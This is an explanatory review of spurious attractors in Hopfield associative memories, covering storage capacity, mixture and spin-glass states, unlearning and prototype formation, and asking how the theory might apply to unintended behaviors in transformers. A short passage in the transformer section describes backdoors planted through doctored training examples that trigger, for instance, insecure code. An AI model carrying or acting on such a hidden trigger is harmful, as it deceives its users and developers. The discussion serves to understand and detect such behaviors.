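# Spurious attractors in associative memory and unintended stored behaviors in transformers

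## Stored patterns, attractors and the question asked of transformers

An associative memory stores a set of items and recovers a whole item from a damaged or partial copy. The best-known mathematical version is the Hopfield network, a network of simple two-state units, or "neurons", that John Hopfield described in 1982. To retrieve an item, a user sets the neurons to the damaged copy, and they repeatedly adjust to one another until the network settles, ideally on the stored item but sometimes on something that nobody stored. Since the 1980s, physicists have developed a detailed theory of these unplanned resting states. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also show stable behaviors that their developers did not intend. The question is whether the theory can be used to predict or detect anything in transformers.

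*Learning About Learning* (Caprioti, Haas and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a network of 100 neurons, drawn as a ten-by-ten grid of squares, that stores three patterns (for students repeating the exercise, it suggests the letters H and X and the sign #). If the network starts from one of the three patterns with 20% of the squares flipped at random, updating restores the pattern. From another starting grid, the same connections and update rule lead the network to settle on a pattern that is none of the three.

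The textbook chapter *Deterministic Hopfield Networks* gives an even smaller example that can be checked by hand, a network of four neurons with a single stored pattern, (1, −1, −1, 1). With one pattern and all neurons updating together, the network moves to the pattern if the starting state agrees with it in more than half of the places, and to the pattern's exact inverse if it agrees in fewer than half. The starting state (−1, 1, −1, −1) agrees only in the third place, so the network goes to the inverse, (−1, 1, 1, −1), and stays there, which makes the inverse a second resting state even though it was not stored.

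### States, attractors and energy

The state of a network is the list of all its units' values at one moment. For N two-state neurons, the list has N entries, each +1 or −1. A stored pattern is a state (or, in a trained model, an example) that training was meant to write into the network. An update rule turns each state into the next one. An attractor is a state or set of states that the system settles into when it starts nearby. It can be a set because some systems settle into a repeating cycle instead of a single fixed state.

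The basin of attraction is the set of starting states that end in a given attractor. Its size indicates how much damage retrieval can repair, but Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, warns against treating that size as a fixed property of a pattern. It depends on the update rule, any noise in the updates, how similar the stored patterns are, and how the experimenter generates the damaged copies. A claim that some behavior has a large basin therefore means little without a description of the disturbances tried.

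An energy function assigns a number to each state, and that number never rises as the network updates. In *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025) compare the state to a ball rolling downhill. Because the energy has a lowest possible value, the ball must stop in some valley or drift along a flat stretch. In the Hopfield network, the valleys, or local minima, are the attractors. Dehghani lists three conditions for the proof that the network stops: symmetric connections (neuron A influences B exactly as strongly as B influences A), no connection from a neuron to itself, and updates of one neuron at a time. If all neurons update at once, the network can flip back and forth between two states forever. Even when the conditions hold, the network may well stop in the wrong valley.

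Transformers generally meet none of these conditions, but they could still have attractors, because attractors can exist without an energy function. The textbook chapter *Memory and Attractor Dynamics*, from *Neuronal Dynamics*, makes this point about networks with asymmetric connections, whose dynamics cannot be described as moving downhill in energy but can still be described in terms of attractors. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) proposes that basins of attraction, with or without an energy function, are what make a system an associative memory. This definition covers many more systems, but some of them lack the energy function that would let one prove they settle. For those, one has to start the system from many nearby states and see where it goes.

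### Overlap, spurious states and mixtures

To say which pattern a network has retrieved, one needs a measure of agreement. The overlap between a state s and a stored pattern ξ is

m = (1/N) Σ ξᵢsᵢ,

where the sum runs over all N neurons. Each neuron that agrees with the pattern contributes +1 and each that disagrees contributes −1. The overlap is 1 for identical states, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for the inverse. A pattern with 20% of its entries flipped has an overlap of 0.6 with the original.

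A spurious state is an attractor that is not one of the stored patterns, such as the inverse in the four-neuron network. Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, explain that most of the others arise because each update pulls the network's state toward every stored pattern, in proportion to its current overlap with that pattern. A state that resembles three patterns equally is pulled toward all three at once, and these pulls can hold it in place between them.

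A mixture state combines several stored patterns. In the standard example, each neuron takes the majority value across three patterns. In a large network with random patterns, the resulting state has an overlap of one half with each of the three and can be stable.

Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, insist on distinguishing "spurious" from "mixture", which writers often use interchangeably because mixtures are the most familiar spurious states. A state is spurious if it has a basin and is not a stored pattern. It is a mixture if it blends stored patterns, whether or not the network would stay there, so a mixture with no basin is not spurious. A spurious state also need not be a mixture. The networks in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* (2026), whose neurons interact in groups larger than pairs, have a spurious attractor with zero alignment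 to the memories, as well as others that correspond to combinations of memories. An investigator who looked only for blends of known patterns would miss the one with zero alignment.

Storing a pattern does not make it an attractor. Pham and colleagues describe an associative memory with two stored patterns that, at some settings, has only one energy minimum, which matches neither pattern. Calling every attractor a "memory" is therefore confusing. Krotov and colleagues use the word for every local minimum, including minima that match no individual training example, which they regard as consolidated knowledge. Dehghani considers it too strong to equate energy minima with memories, since the designer intended only some of the minima. The disagreement is about words, but it obscures the fact that an attractor nobody stored may be either an error or a sensible generalization from the stored patterns.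 Its stability does not show which it is.

### What a transformer does, and where it could store something

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a contribution from the vector at each position and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

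A transformer has attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention moves information between positions. The model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the values. This resembles a lookup by similarity, and the formula matches one update of a modern kind of Hopfield network. Feed-forward layers process each position separately. They multiply the vector by one matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function and multiply the result by a second matrix. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

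Something could be stored, or could settle, in three different places.

- The weights are the numbers inside the matrices. Training sets them, and in ordinary use they stay fixed. They correspond to the connections of a Hopfield network, and whatever the model retains from its training data is in them.
- The context window is the text that the model can read at one time. Attention computes its keys and values from this text, so a prompt supplies a temporary set of items to look up. When the window empties, the set is gone.
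- The loop is the cycle in which output becomes input. Here the state is the text itself, and the update rule is one run of the model plus the choice of a token.

Some systems extend the loop by saving text outside the model. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) concerns agents, programs in which a language model takes actions and keeps records of them for later use. An error in an ordinary answer disappears with the context. If the agent writes the error into its records, it can retrieve the error on later turns, act on it, and record the outcome as fresh evidence. (The word "spurious" in that paper refers to spurious correlation, a misleading statistical cue, and has nothing to do with attractors.)

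The three places differ a good deal in how well they fit the theory. A single run through the layers has a fixed length. Krotov and colleagues point out that a network with ten layers must produce its output after exactly ten steps, however hard the question, whereas an associative memory runs until its state stops changing. Each layer of an ordinary transformer also has its own weights, so the run does not apply one rule repeatedly. To speak of an attractor inside the model, a researcher has to do something more, such as disturb the residual stream at one layer and measure whether later layers cancel the disturbance.

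The generation loop applies the same rule repeatedly, which makes it the more natural place to look for attractors. If the program always picks the likeliest token and the model reads only a fixed number of recent tokens, there are finitely many possible states, so the text must eventually repeat. This holds for any such program, but it does not show that the repetition starts early enough to observe, or that different starting texts lead to the same repetition. Most deployed systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the most one can expect is a pattern to which the text tends to return.

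### Three kinds of unintended behavior

"Unintended stored behavior" covers at least three things that the theory would class differently.

Memorized training text is the clearest example of an unintended stored behavior. Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which raises privacy and copyright problems. Developers seldom want this, but in associative memory terms the passage is a stored pattern and reproducing it is a successful retrieval. Pham explains why training favors memorization. The usual objective rewards a model only for assigning high probability to the training examples, so a model without any limits on its form would do best by reproducing those examples and nothing more. Real models generalize because their structure, size and training method keep them from reaching that solution.

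A backdoor is a behavior trained into a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. An attacker might plant one by adding doctored examples to the training data. Because those examples teach the behavior, it too is a stored pattern, although the model's developer did not intend it.

Behavior is spurious in the strict sense only if the model returns to it from many starting points and it matches nothing in the training data. A theory of spurious states may still help with memorized text and backdoors, since all attractors have basins and a method that finds basins might find any of them. But finding a backdoor this way would not confirm the theory's account of how spurious attractors form.

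Pham and colleagues apply this distinction to image generators by generating a very large set of samples and looking for duplicates. A sample is memorized if it has copies in both the training set and the generated set. It is spurious if it has copies among the generated images but none in the training set, and generalized if it has no copies in either. Novelty alone is therefore not a sign of a spurious state; the model must also produce the same new output repeatedly. The procedure can be applied to text with some difficulty, since it requires access to the training data and a decision about how similar two passages must be to count as copies. A backdoor can also produce output that appears nowhere in the data word for word, such as newly written insecure code, even though the model learned the behavior from doctored examples.

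### Three tests for each case

Almost anything that recurs can easily be called an attractor, so the same three questions must be asked about every case, from the Hopfield network to deployed language models.

A system can have spurious attractors only if its dynamics settle. Showing that they do requires naming the state and the update rule, and demonstrating that the system returns to where it settled after a disturbance. Training a network to predict each part of an example from all the other parts can create basins of attraction without an energy function, which Pham gives as a reason to expect them in language models. However, the models in that work can revise any word of a passage repeatedly. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the earlier ones only and never changes it afterward, so the argument does not apply to it without further work.

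In a Hopfield network, the experimenter chooses the stored patterns and so knows what they are. A language model's training data may be enormous or secret, and it is often unclear whether a sentence, a fact or a habit of style should count as one pattern. Pham concedes that the field lacks an account of what generative models store and where. Without a list of stored patterns, nobody can tell a spurious state from a memorized passage that they have failed to find in the training data.

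The question is whether the theory predicted something that somebody later measured. The prediction can be a number, such as the load (the number of stored patterns relative to the size of the network) at which recall fails. It can also be an ordering, for instance that spurious states should appear as the training set outgrows the model's capacity to memorize. A description in terms of basins and valleys does not count if it came after the behavior was known and would have fitted the opposite result equally well.

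## The original Hopfield network: false memories and the capacity limit

All three questions have clear answers for the Hopfield network. The network provably settles, the experimenter chooses the stored patterns, and physicists have calculated how many patterns it can hold, what spurious states it has, and when each kind disappears. Claims about spurious states in other systems usually start from these results, but some of the results depend heavily on details of the network.

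### Storing patterns and settling

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used neurons with the values 0 and 1, but noted that −1 and +1 would double the storage at a given accuracy. Most later theory uses −1 and +1. To store p patterns in N neurons, one sets the connection between neurons i and j to

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ_μ ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ, with Jᵢᵢ = 0,

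where ξᵢ^μ is the value of neuron i in pattern μ and the sum runs over all p patterns. Each pattern adds 1/N to the connection if the two neurons have the same value in it, and subtracts 1/N if they differ. This is a version of Hebb's rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection between two brain cells grows stronger when both are active together. As Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, explain, the change from 0 and 1 to −1 and +1 lets the rule weaken connections as well as strengthen them.

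To run the network, one picks a neuron at random, adds up its inputs from the others, and sets the neuron to the sign of the total. Physicists call this total the local field:

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ.

The energy of a state is

E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

The energy never rises. Suppose an update flips neuron i. Only the terms containing sᵢ change, and because the connections are symmetric, those terms add up to −hᵢsᵢ. Before the flip, sᵢ and hᵢ have opposite signs, so the terms contribute +|hᵢ|. After the flip they contribute −|hᵢ|, so the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. Since the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach one in which no update would flip a neuron.

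Coolen (2000), in *Statistical Mechanics of Recurrent Neural Networks I. Statics*, proves that a symmetric network that updates all neurons at once eventually either settles into one state or alternates between two, because a different quantity, −Σ|hᵢ|, never increases.

The proof fails without symmetry, although much of the behavior can remain. Hopfield ran networks of 30 neurons with random, asymmetric connections. He started one such network from random states 50 times, and every run finished in one of two or three end states. The end state was usually fixed, but occasionally the network entered a simple cycle or wandered within a small region.

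### Recall as a contest between signal and noise

Suppose the network is exactly in pattern 1. Putting the formula for the connections into the local field splits it, for large N, into two parts:

hᵢ = ξᵢ¹ + (1/N) Σ_{μ>1} Σ_{j≠i} ξᵢ^μ ξⱼ^μ ξⱼ¹.

The first part is the signal, which pushes neuron i toward its value in pattern 1. The second part is cross-talk, the interference from all the other patterns. If the patterns are random, cross-talk is a sum of roughly pN terms, each equally likely to be +1/N or −1/N. Its average is zero and its variance is about p/N, a ratio called the load and written α.

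A neuron's stability margin is hᵢsᵢ. An update does not change a neuron with a positive margin, and a larger margin takes more interference to overcome. In a stored pattern, every neuron has a margin of 1 plus cross-talk, so a neuron flips only if its cross-talk falls below −1. With 50 random patterns in 1,000 neurons, that threshold is about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, and flips almost never happen. With 138 patterns, it is 2.7 standard deviations below, and about one neuron in 280 flips at the first update.

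The same calculation shows how the network corrects a damaged pattern. If the starting state has overlap m with pattern 1, the signal is m instead of 1. A copy with 20% of its neurons flipped still gives every neuron, including the flipped ones, a signal of 0.6, which easily exceeds the cross-talk at low load.

Hopfield used this kind of estimate to predict error rates, then compared the predictions with simulations. For 10 patterns in 100 neurons with values 0 and 1, the estimate was a 0.91% chance of error for each neuron and a 40% chance that a pattern would have no errors. In the simulations, about 60% of patterns had no errors. With five patterns, nearly all were stable. With 15, about half led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to quite different states. Hopfield concluded that a network could remember about 0.15N patterns before errors became severe.

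### The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron

The signal-to-noise estimate describes only the first update. Each wrong flip weakens the signal for the neurons updated next. The flips also go in the directions favored by the other patterns, so the state overlaps slightly more with those patterns and the cross-talk grows. Coolen shows that ignoring this feedback and treating the errors as independent at every step gives a limit of 2/π, or about 0.64 patterns per neuron, which is more than four times the actual limit.

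Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, worked out the effect of the feedback. They considered random patterns in an infinitely large network at a fixed load, and averaged over the choice of patterns with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. For updates without randomness, their equations for the overlap m between the settled state and the stored pattern are

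m = erf(m / √(2αr)),

r = 1/(1 − C)², where C = √(2/(παr)) exp(−m²/(2αr)).

Here erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The product αr is the variance of the cross-talk after the network has settled, so r measures how much the feedback has amplified that variance.

When α is below 0.138, the equations have a solution with m close to 1. At the limit, r is about 1.5 and m is 0.967, so roughly 1.5% of the neurons are wrong. Above the limit, the only solution is m = 0. As patterns are added, retrieval therefore stays almost perfect up to the limit and then fails for all the patterns together.

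McEliece and colleagues (1987), in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, proved a much lower limit because they required the network to recover patterns with no errors. Under that requirement, the network can hold about N/(2 ln N) patterns if most of them must be recoverable, and N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 72 and 36 patterns, compared with 138 if a few wrong neurons are acceptable. Amit and colleagues reconciled the two approaches by calculating the expected number of wrong neurons, N √(α/2π) exp(−1/(2α)). The fraction of wrong neurons is tiny at low load, but in a large network it still amounts to at least one neuron unless the load is below 1/(2 ln N).

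Above the limit, the network still settles, since the energy argument holds for any symmetric connections, but it settles into the wrong state. *Statistical mechanics of neural networks near saturation* (1987), a longer paper by the same three physicists, reports that in simulations above the limit, the final states keep some overlap with the stored patterns, whereas the theory gives zero. These states contain too many errors to be useful. Amit and colleagues had allowed for such states, whose energy no single flip can lower, but which random disturbances destroy far faster than they destroy true retrieval states.

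Some information about the patterns survives even extreme overloading. After Hopfield stored 500 patterns in 100 neurons, none of them was stable, but one could still usually tell a stored pattern from an unfamiliar state because fewer neurons flipped in the first moments. To prevent the collapse, Hopfield suggested restricting each connection to whole-number values from −3 to 3 and discarding any change that would take it outside that range. New patterns then gradually overwrite old ones, and the network keeps the most recent.

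The 0.138 limit comes from a replica calculation that assumes a symmetry Amit and colleagues knew to be wrong at low noise, and they expected the correct value to be slightly higher. *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models* (Steffan and Kühn, 1994) relaxed the assumption, which raised the limit only from 0.1379 to 0.1382. Simulations give about 0.145. Hopfield had already found the approximate limit in simulations, so the theory explained a known result, but its figures for the error rate at the limit and for the disappearance of the various spurious states went beyond what he had measured.

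### A mixture of three patterns

Substituting the connections into the energy gives a convenient formula. When the number of patterns is small compared with N, the energy per neuron is

E/N = −½ Σ_μ m_μ²,

where m_μ is the overlap with pattern μ. For a stored pattern, this gives −1/2.

For three random patterns, the majority mixture is sᵢ = sign(ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³). McGraw and Menzinger analyze this case neuron by neuron in *Bistable Gradient Networks in the Thermodynamic Limit*. The three patterns' values at a neuron have eight equally likely combinations. All three values are the same in two of these combinations, so the patterns agree at a quarter of the neurons. At the other three quarters, two patterns agree and the third differs.

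Pattern 1 agrees with the mixture at every unanimous neuron and at two thirds of the split ones. They agree at 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 of the neurons, so their overlap is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. By symmetry, the overlaps with patterns 2 and 3 are also 1/2. The energy per neuron is −½ × 3 × (1/2)² = −3/8, which is higher than the −1/2 of a stored pattern.

To see whether the mixture is stable, one needs the local field:

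hᵢ = ½(ξᵢ¹ + ξᵢ² + ξᵢ³).

At a unanimous neuron, the three values add up to 3 or −3, so the margin is 3/2. At a split neuron, two of the values cancel, so the margin is 1/2. Every margin is positive, so no neuron flips and the mixture is an attractor.

The mixture also differs from a stored pattern in its margins. Every neuron in a stored pattern has a margin of 1. In the mixture, a quarter of the neurons have a larger margin, but the other three quarters have a margin of only 1/2, so these flip first when the network is disturbed.

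The same calculation works for any odd number of patterns:

| Patterns combined | Overlap with each | Energy per neuron | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (a stored pattern) | 1 | −0.500 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | −0.375 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 3/8 | −0.352 | 3/8 |
| 7 | 5/16 | −0.342 | 5/16 |
| very many | near 0 | −0.318 (that is, −1/π) | near 0 |

Ties make mixtures of an even number of patterns unstable. Two random patterns disagree at half of the neurons, where their sum is zero and the majority rule does not determine a state. Suppose we set a random half of these tied neurons to match pattern 1 and the rest to match pattern 2. The state then has an overlap of 1/2 with both patterns, and the field at every tied neuron is zero. If a few tied neurons switch to pattern 1, its overlap rises to 1/2 + δ and the other falls to 1/2 − δ. This creates a small field toward pattern 1 at every tied neuron,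 and the field grows as more of them switch, until the network reaches pattern 1. The energy falls throughout, from −1/4 to −1/2. Coolen proves that two-pattern mixtures are unstable at every noise level, and finds numerically that among larger mixtures only the odd ones can be stable. This fits Hopfield's example in which a stimulus that is 60% one item and 40% another most likely leads the network to the first item, whereas a purely linear memory would return a blend.

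These results are for unrelated patterns. In one of Coolen's simulations, a network of 841 neurons storing ten pictures recovered a picture from a copy with 40% of its neurons corrupted. From a random start, the network settled into a mixture, which was especially stable because the pictures involved resembled one another. (Similar patterns can also produce prototype states, which represent what a group has in common.)

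### How noise removes mixtures, and how many there are

Randomness in the updates can improve this memory. In the standard noisy version, a neuron takes the sign of its field with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2|hᵢ|/T)). The temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 0 the neuron always takes the sign of its field, and at very high T it takes either sign with nearly equal probability.

With few patterns in a large network, stored patterns remain attractors up to T = 1. *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) shows that mixtures become stable only below about T = 0.46. The margins explain most of the difference. At T = 0.46, a neuron with a margin of 1/2 takes the wrong value about 10% of the time, and one with a margin of 1 only about 1.3% of the time. Errors reduce the overlaps, which weakens the fields and allows more errors. This feedback destabilizes the mixture, while a stored pattern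 keeps an overlap of about 0.97. Running the network somewhat above 0.46 therefore removes the mixtures but leaves a few neurons wrong at any moment. Mixtures of five or more patterns have smaller margins and disappear at lower temperatures.

The number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of stored patterns. Each pattern can enter the sum with a plus sign or a minus sign, or be left out, so p patterns give 3^p combinations. About half of these contain an odd number of patterns. For three patterns there are 14 odd combinations: the patterns themselves, their inverses and eight mixtures. For ten patterns there are 29,524, and all but 20 are mixtures. McGraw and Menzinger note that unequal mixtures also exist.

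A network can have many spurious states without usually ending up in one. Hopfield stored five patterns in a network of 30 neurons and started it from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored pattern or its inverse, 10% in stable states "of no obvious meaning", and 5% very close to a stored pattern. The network reached some stored states 20 times as often as others. The load in this experiment was 0.167, above the theoretical limit, so the limit cannot be applied to such small networks without caution.

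### Spin-glass states and rising load

Amit and colleagues found another solution to their equations, in which the neurons' states stay fixed but have negligible overlap with every individual pattern. They called this spin-glass state "truly 'spurious'". The name spin glass comes from certain magnetic alloys, in which conflicting forces between the atoms hold them in a fixed but disordered arrangement.

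A spin-glass state is not independent of what the network has stored. It has a slightly larger overlap with a great many patterns than a random state would have. For 100 patterns in 1,000 neurons, the equations give a typical overlap of about 0.11, compared with 0.03 for a random state. No single overlap stands out, but together they lower the energy to

E/N = −1/π − √(2α/π).

As the load approaches zero, the energy of the spin-glass states approaches −1/π, which is also the energy of a mixture of very many patterns. Amit and colleagues took this as a sign that the mixtures of infinitely many patterns merge into the spin-glass phase. The formula shows that adding patterns lowers the energy of the spin-glass states. The energy of a retrieval state stays near −1/2, and the two energies become equal at a load of about 0.05.

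With no noise in the updates, an increasing load takes the network through four stages:

| Load (patterns per neuron) | Three-pattern mixtures | Stored patterns | Spin-glass states |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.03 | stable | stable, lowest energy | stable |
| 0.03 to 0.051 | gone | stable, lowest energy | stable |
| 0.051 to 0.138 | gone | stable, but no longer lowest | lowest energy |
| above 0.138 | gone | gone | the only kind left |

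The 1987 paper gives the same thresholds, rounded to 0.03, 0.05 and 0.14. In a network of 1,000 neurons, they correspond to about 30, 51 and 138 patterns. Mixtures of more than three patterns disappear at lower loads than three-pattern mixtures, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of patterns they combine.

Mixtures vanish as the network fills up, even though more patterns mean more possible mixtures. This happens because cross-talk acts much like temperature. It adds a fixed disturbance to every neuron and destroys the states with small margins first. The effects of cross-talk and temperature also add up. At a load of 0.02, three-pattern mixtures are stable only below T = 0.14, compared with 0.46 when the load is negligible.

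At loads between 0.051 and 0.138, retrieval works even though spin-glass states have lower energy than the stored patterns. The energy barriers between the two kinds of state grow in proportion to N, so a large network that starts near a stored pattern stays there for an extremely long time. A search for unintended attractors that looks for the lowest-energy state would find a spin-glass state, which may have little to do with how the network behaves from a reasonable starting point.

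The type of spurious state therefore depends on how heavily the network is loaded. A lightly loaded network has recognizable blends of stored patterns, while one close to its limit also has states that don't resemble any particular pattern. An investigator who found blends in a classical Hopfield network storing random patterns could conclude that it was far below capacity.

### Other kinds of neuron

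All of this depends on neurons being either fully on or fully off. In *Disappearance of Spurious States in Analog Associative Memories*, Roudi and Treves studied threshold-linear neurons, which give no output below a certain input and an output proportional to the excess above it. These are more like real neurons, whose firing rates vary continuously, than on-off neurons are. They illustrate the problem of spurious attractors with a memory that has stored a horse and a donkey. When shown a mule, the memory should settle on one of the two, but a spurious attractor for the mule would trap it in between.

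Roudi and Treves calculated when a symmetric mixture, one with equal overlaps with two or more patterns, is stable. The answer depended on the patterns as well as the neurons. If the stored patterns had only two activity levels, mixtures of two or three patterns were stable in a limited range of loads and activity levels. (The original network does not allow stable two-pattern mixtures.) If the patterns had three levels or a continuous range, they found no stable mixtures. Removing most of the connections did not change this. In simulations with 10,000 neurons that started equally close to three patterns, the network with two-level patterns could keep all three overlaps, while the network with three-level patterns always settled into one pattern.

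Roudi and Treves concluded that stable mixtures were "almost a pathological feature" of binary coding. Their calculation covers only symmetric mixtures, so it does not rule out every spurious state, though they cite earlier work in which threshold-linear neurons also greatly restricted the spin-glass states. Their finding is still a serious obstacle to applying the classical results to other systems. A transformer's activations are continuous, and the three-pattern calculation does not show that such a network should have stable mixtures.

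McGraw and Menzinger kept Hebb's rule but changed the neurons in another way. Each neuron in their network takes continuous values but tends on its own to stay near +1 or −1, and a separate setting controls the coupling, or how strongly the neurons influence one another. The three-pattern mixtures remained, but the basins of the spurious states were noticeably smaller than in the Hopfield network, even without noise. When the coupling was weak, the network also had a kind of spurious state that the Hopfield network lacks. Changing the neurons can therefore remove one kind of spurious state, shrink the basins of another or introduce a third, even with the same stored patterns.

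Cross-talk can increase capacity under a different learning rule. In the original network, the small overlaps with other patterns average out to zero and only add noise. Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, used a learning rule inferred from recordings in living brains. Under this rule, the overlaps jointly lower the average input to the neurons, which keeps neurons that should be quiet from firing and lets the network retrieve more patterns. Such neurons make up 3–5% of those firing at more than half the maximum rate, but would make up 20–25% without this effect. The "spurious overlaps" in the title are this cross-talk during a successful retrieval, and have no basins of their own.

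### Unlearning

Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer proposed the first remedy for spurious states in *"Unlearning" has a stabilizing effect in collective memories* (1983). Their procedure starts the network in a random state and lets it settle. It then applies Hebb's rule in reverse to the state s where the network stopped, changing each connection by a small amount:

Jᵢⱼ → Jᵢⱼ − (ε/N) sᵢsⱼ.

One repeats this many times from new random states. The procedure never checks whether s is a stored pattern, so it needs no list of the patterns. (Machine-learning researchers now also use "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data from a model, which is a different task.)

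The margins from the three-pattern calculation show why this can work. Suppose the network repeatedly settles into the same mixture, and the reductions add up to 1/2. Each reduction lowers the mixture's margins by the full amount, so the smallest fall from 1/2 to 0 and the mixture is about to become unstable. The three stored patterns each have an overlap of only 1/2 with the mixture, so their margins fall by half as much, from 1 to 3/4, at the neurons where they agree with it, and rise at the neurons where they disagree.

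When the network settles into a stored pattern instead, the procedure weakens that pattern. This is partly useful because the network reaches patterns with large basins more often, so the procedure weakens them more and the stored patterns become more equally accessible. In simulations of networks with 30 to 1,000 neurons, Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer found that unlearning improved access to stored patterns and reduced access to spurious ones. They noted the similarity to Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison's proposal that dreaming serves to weaken unwanted associations in the brain.

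The main limitation of unlearning is that one has to know when to stop. Stored patterns can withstand more unlearning than mixtures can, but too much erases them as well, and the rule provides no way to tell when this is about to happen. An experimenter who knows the stored patterns can test them along the way, but then the procedure loses the advantage of not needing a list of them.

In 1987, Kleinfeld and Pendergraft showed in simulations that unlearning also increases capacity substantially. In *Dreaming neural networks* (2019), Fachechi, Agliari and Barra analyzed a related procedure that strengthens the stored patterns while removing spurious ones, and found that it can reach a load of 1, the theoretical maximum for symmetric networks. With enough "dreaming", the network's connections approach those of the projection rule, an alternative to Hebb's rule. Yampolskaya and Mehta explain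 that the projection rule uses the correlations among the stored patterns to cancel the interference between them. It computes the connections directly but needs all the patterns at once, whereas the 1983 procedure needs only the network and a supply of random starting states.

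## Hopfield networks trained on similar examples

The limit of 0.138 patterns per neuron applies to random, unrelated patterns. Real data usually share features, as two photographs of shoes do. A Hopfield network that stores too many related examples still loses the individual examples, but it can gain attractors that represent what they have in common.

These attractors are spurious states. Pham observes that researchers treated such states as defects to remove for most of the field's history. With the newer results, attention has shifted from how much a network can store to when it passes from memorization to generalization, a question Pham also asks about image generators.

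### Prototypes

Suppose an experimenter makes many copies of a random template, flips each neuron of each copy with probability p, and stores only the copies. In *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning*, McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) worked out when the template itself becomes an attractor. They call such an attractor a prototype state, after the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on how people learn categories.

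Hebb's rule multiplies the values of two neurons. In a noisy copy, each value matches the template with probability 1 − p, so on average the copy contributes (1 − 2p)² times as much to a connection as the template would have. M copies together give the template a strength of

M(1 − 2p)² = M(1 − 4p + 4p²).

With 100 copies and a noise rate of 0.2, the strength is 100 × 0.36 = 36. This has roughly the same effect as storing the template 36 times, even though the template never appeared in training.

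With the same numbers, the copies stop being attractors. If the network starts in one of the copies, that copy's own contribution holds each neuron in place with a signal of 1. The other 99 copies push each neuron toward the template with a signal of about 21, because each overlaps with the starting copy by 0.36 and their values at a neuron average 0.6 times the template's. At the 20% of neurons where the starting copy differs from the template, the push toward the template is stronger, so those neurons flip.

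As the number of copies grows, the connections approach those of a network that stores the templates directly, apart from a constant factor. The usual limit then applies to templates instead of copies, so McAlister and colleagues give a capacity of 0.138 templates per neuron. For a limited number of copies, Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, calculated how the capacity depends on that number and on the copies' noise. The results closely match simulations of networks with around 1,000 neurons.

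McAlister and colleagues tested their predictions by starting networks near the templates 100,000 times per experiment and recording where the networks settled. In one experiment, a network of 250 neurons stored noisy copies of a single template along with unrelated random patterns. With 1,000 unrelated patterns and few copies, the most common end state was far from the template even at a noise rate of 0.15. As the number of copies increased, that distance fell to nearly zero and almost every run ended in the same state.

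With several templates, the outcome depended on their number. At 0.05 templates per neuron, the network settled almost exactly on the templates, even when the copies were very noisy. At 0.5 templates per neuron, more copies did not help. Near the limit, prototypes formed if the noise was low, but at noise rates of 0.3 and above, the end states were a significant distance from the templates.

In an intermediate range, the network retrieves neither copies of its training examples nor the templates behind them. It has too many examples to store them all, but too few examples of each template, or too much noise, to make the template stable. A developer who sees memorization fail therefore cannot conclude that the network has generalized.

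### Useful and harmful mixtures

A prototype is a mixture of stored examples because each of its neurons takes the majority value among those examples. Benedetti, Dotsenko and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks*, distinguish mixtures of examples from the same group, which help the network generalize, from mixtures across groups, which do not. They say that a network generalizes if its attractor overlaps more with the template than with any single example.

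Given this distinction, the goal of unlearning is to remove the mixtures across groups and keep those within a group. Benedetti and colleagues describe earlier work that did this by stopping the procedure at the right moment. Continuing until every spurious state was gone would also have removed the mixtures within a group, which are the generalizations. The projection rule has a similar drawback, because it cancels the correlations among the examples, so each example gets its own attractor and the template gets none.

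Benedetti and colleagues propose a compromise that corrects for the expected correlations between examples of the same group, instead of those measured in the training set. They tested it on networks of 8,192 neurons with four examples per template, each differing from its template in about one neuron in eight. Starting from a template, a network could settle into a state that overlapped equally with all four examples, one that favored a single example, or one that favored three and left out the fourth. Their theory predicted the overlaps almost exactly at low load, but was less accurate near the loads at which these states disappear. All three kinds of state had nearly the same overlap with the template, so telling them apart required measuring the overlaps with individual examples.

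Data can also have groups within groups. In *Hierarchical Prototype Emergence in Modern Hopfield Models*, Cowsik and Sriram (2026) studied a tree in which each template produces noisy versions of itself, which serve as templates for the next generation. The network stores only the last generation. Its energy function is steeper than Hopfield's, which makes it more sensitive to the closest match. One calculation used seven generations and a noise rate of 0.25 at each step. With six versions per template, only the stored examples were stable. With 15, the templates at every level were stable too, as generalizations of the stored examples. With 60, only the original template, the broadest generalization, was stable.

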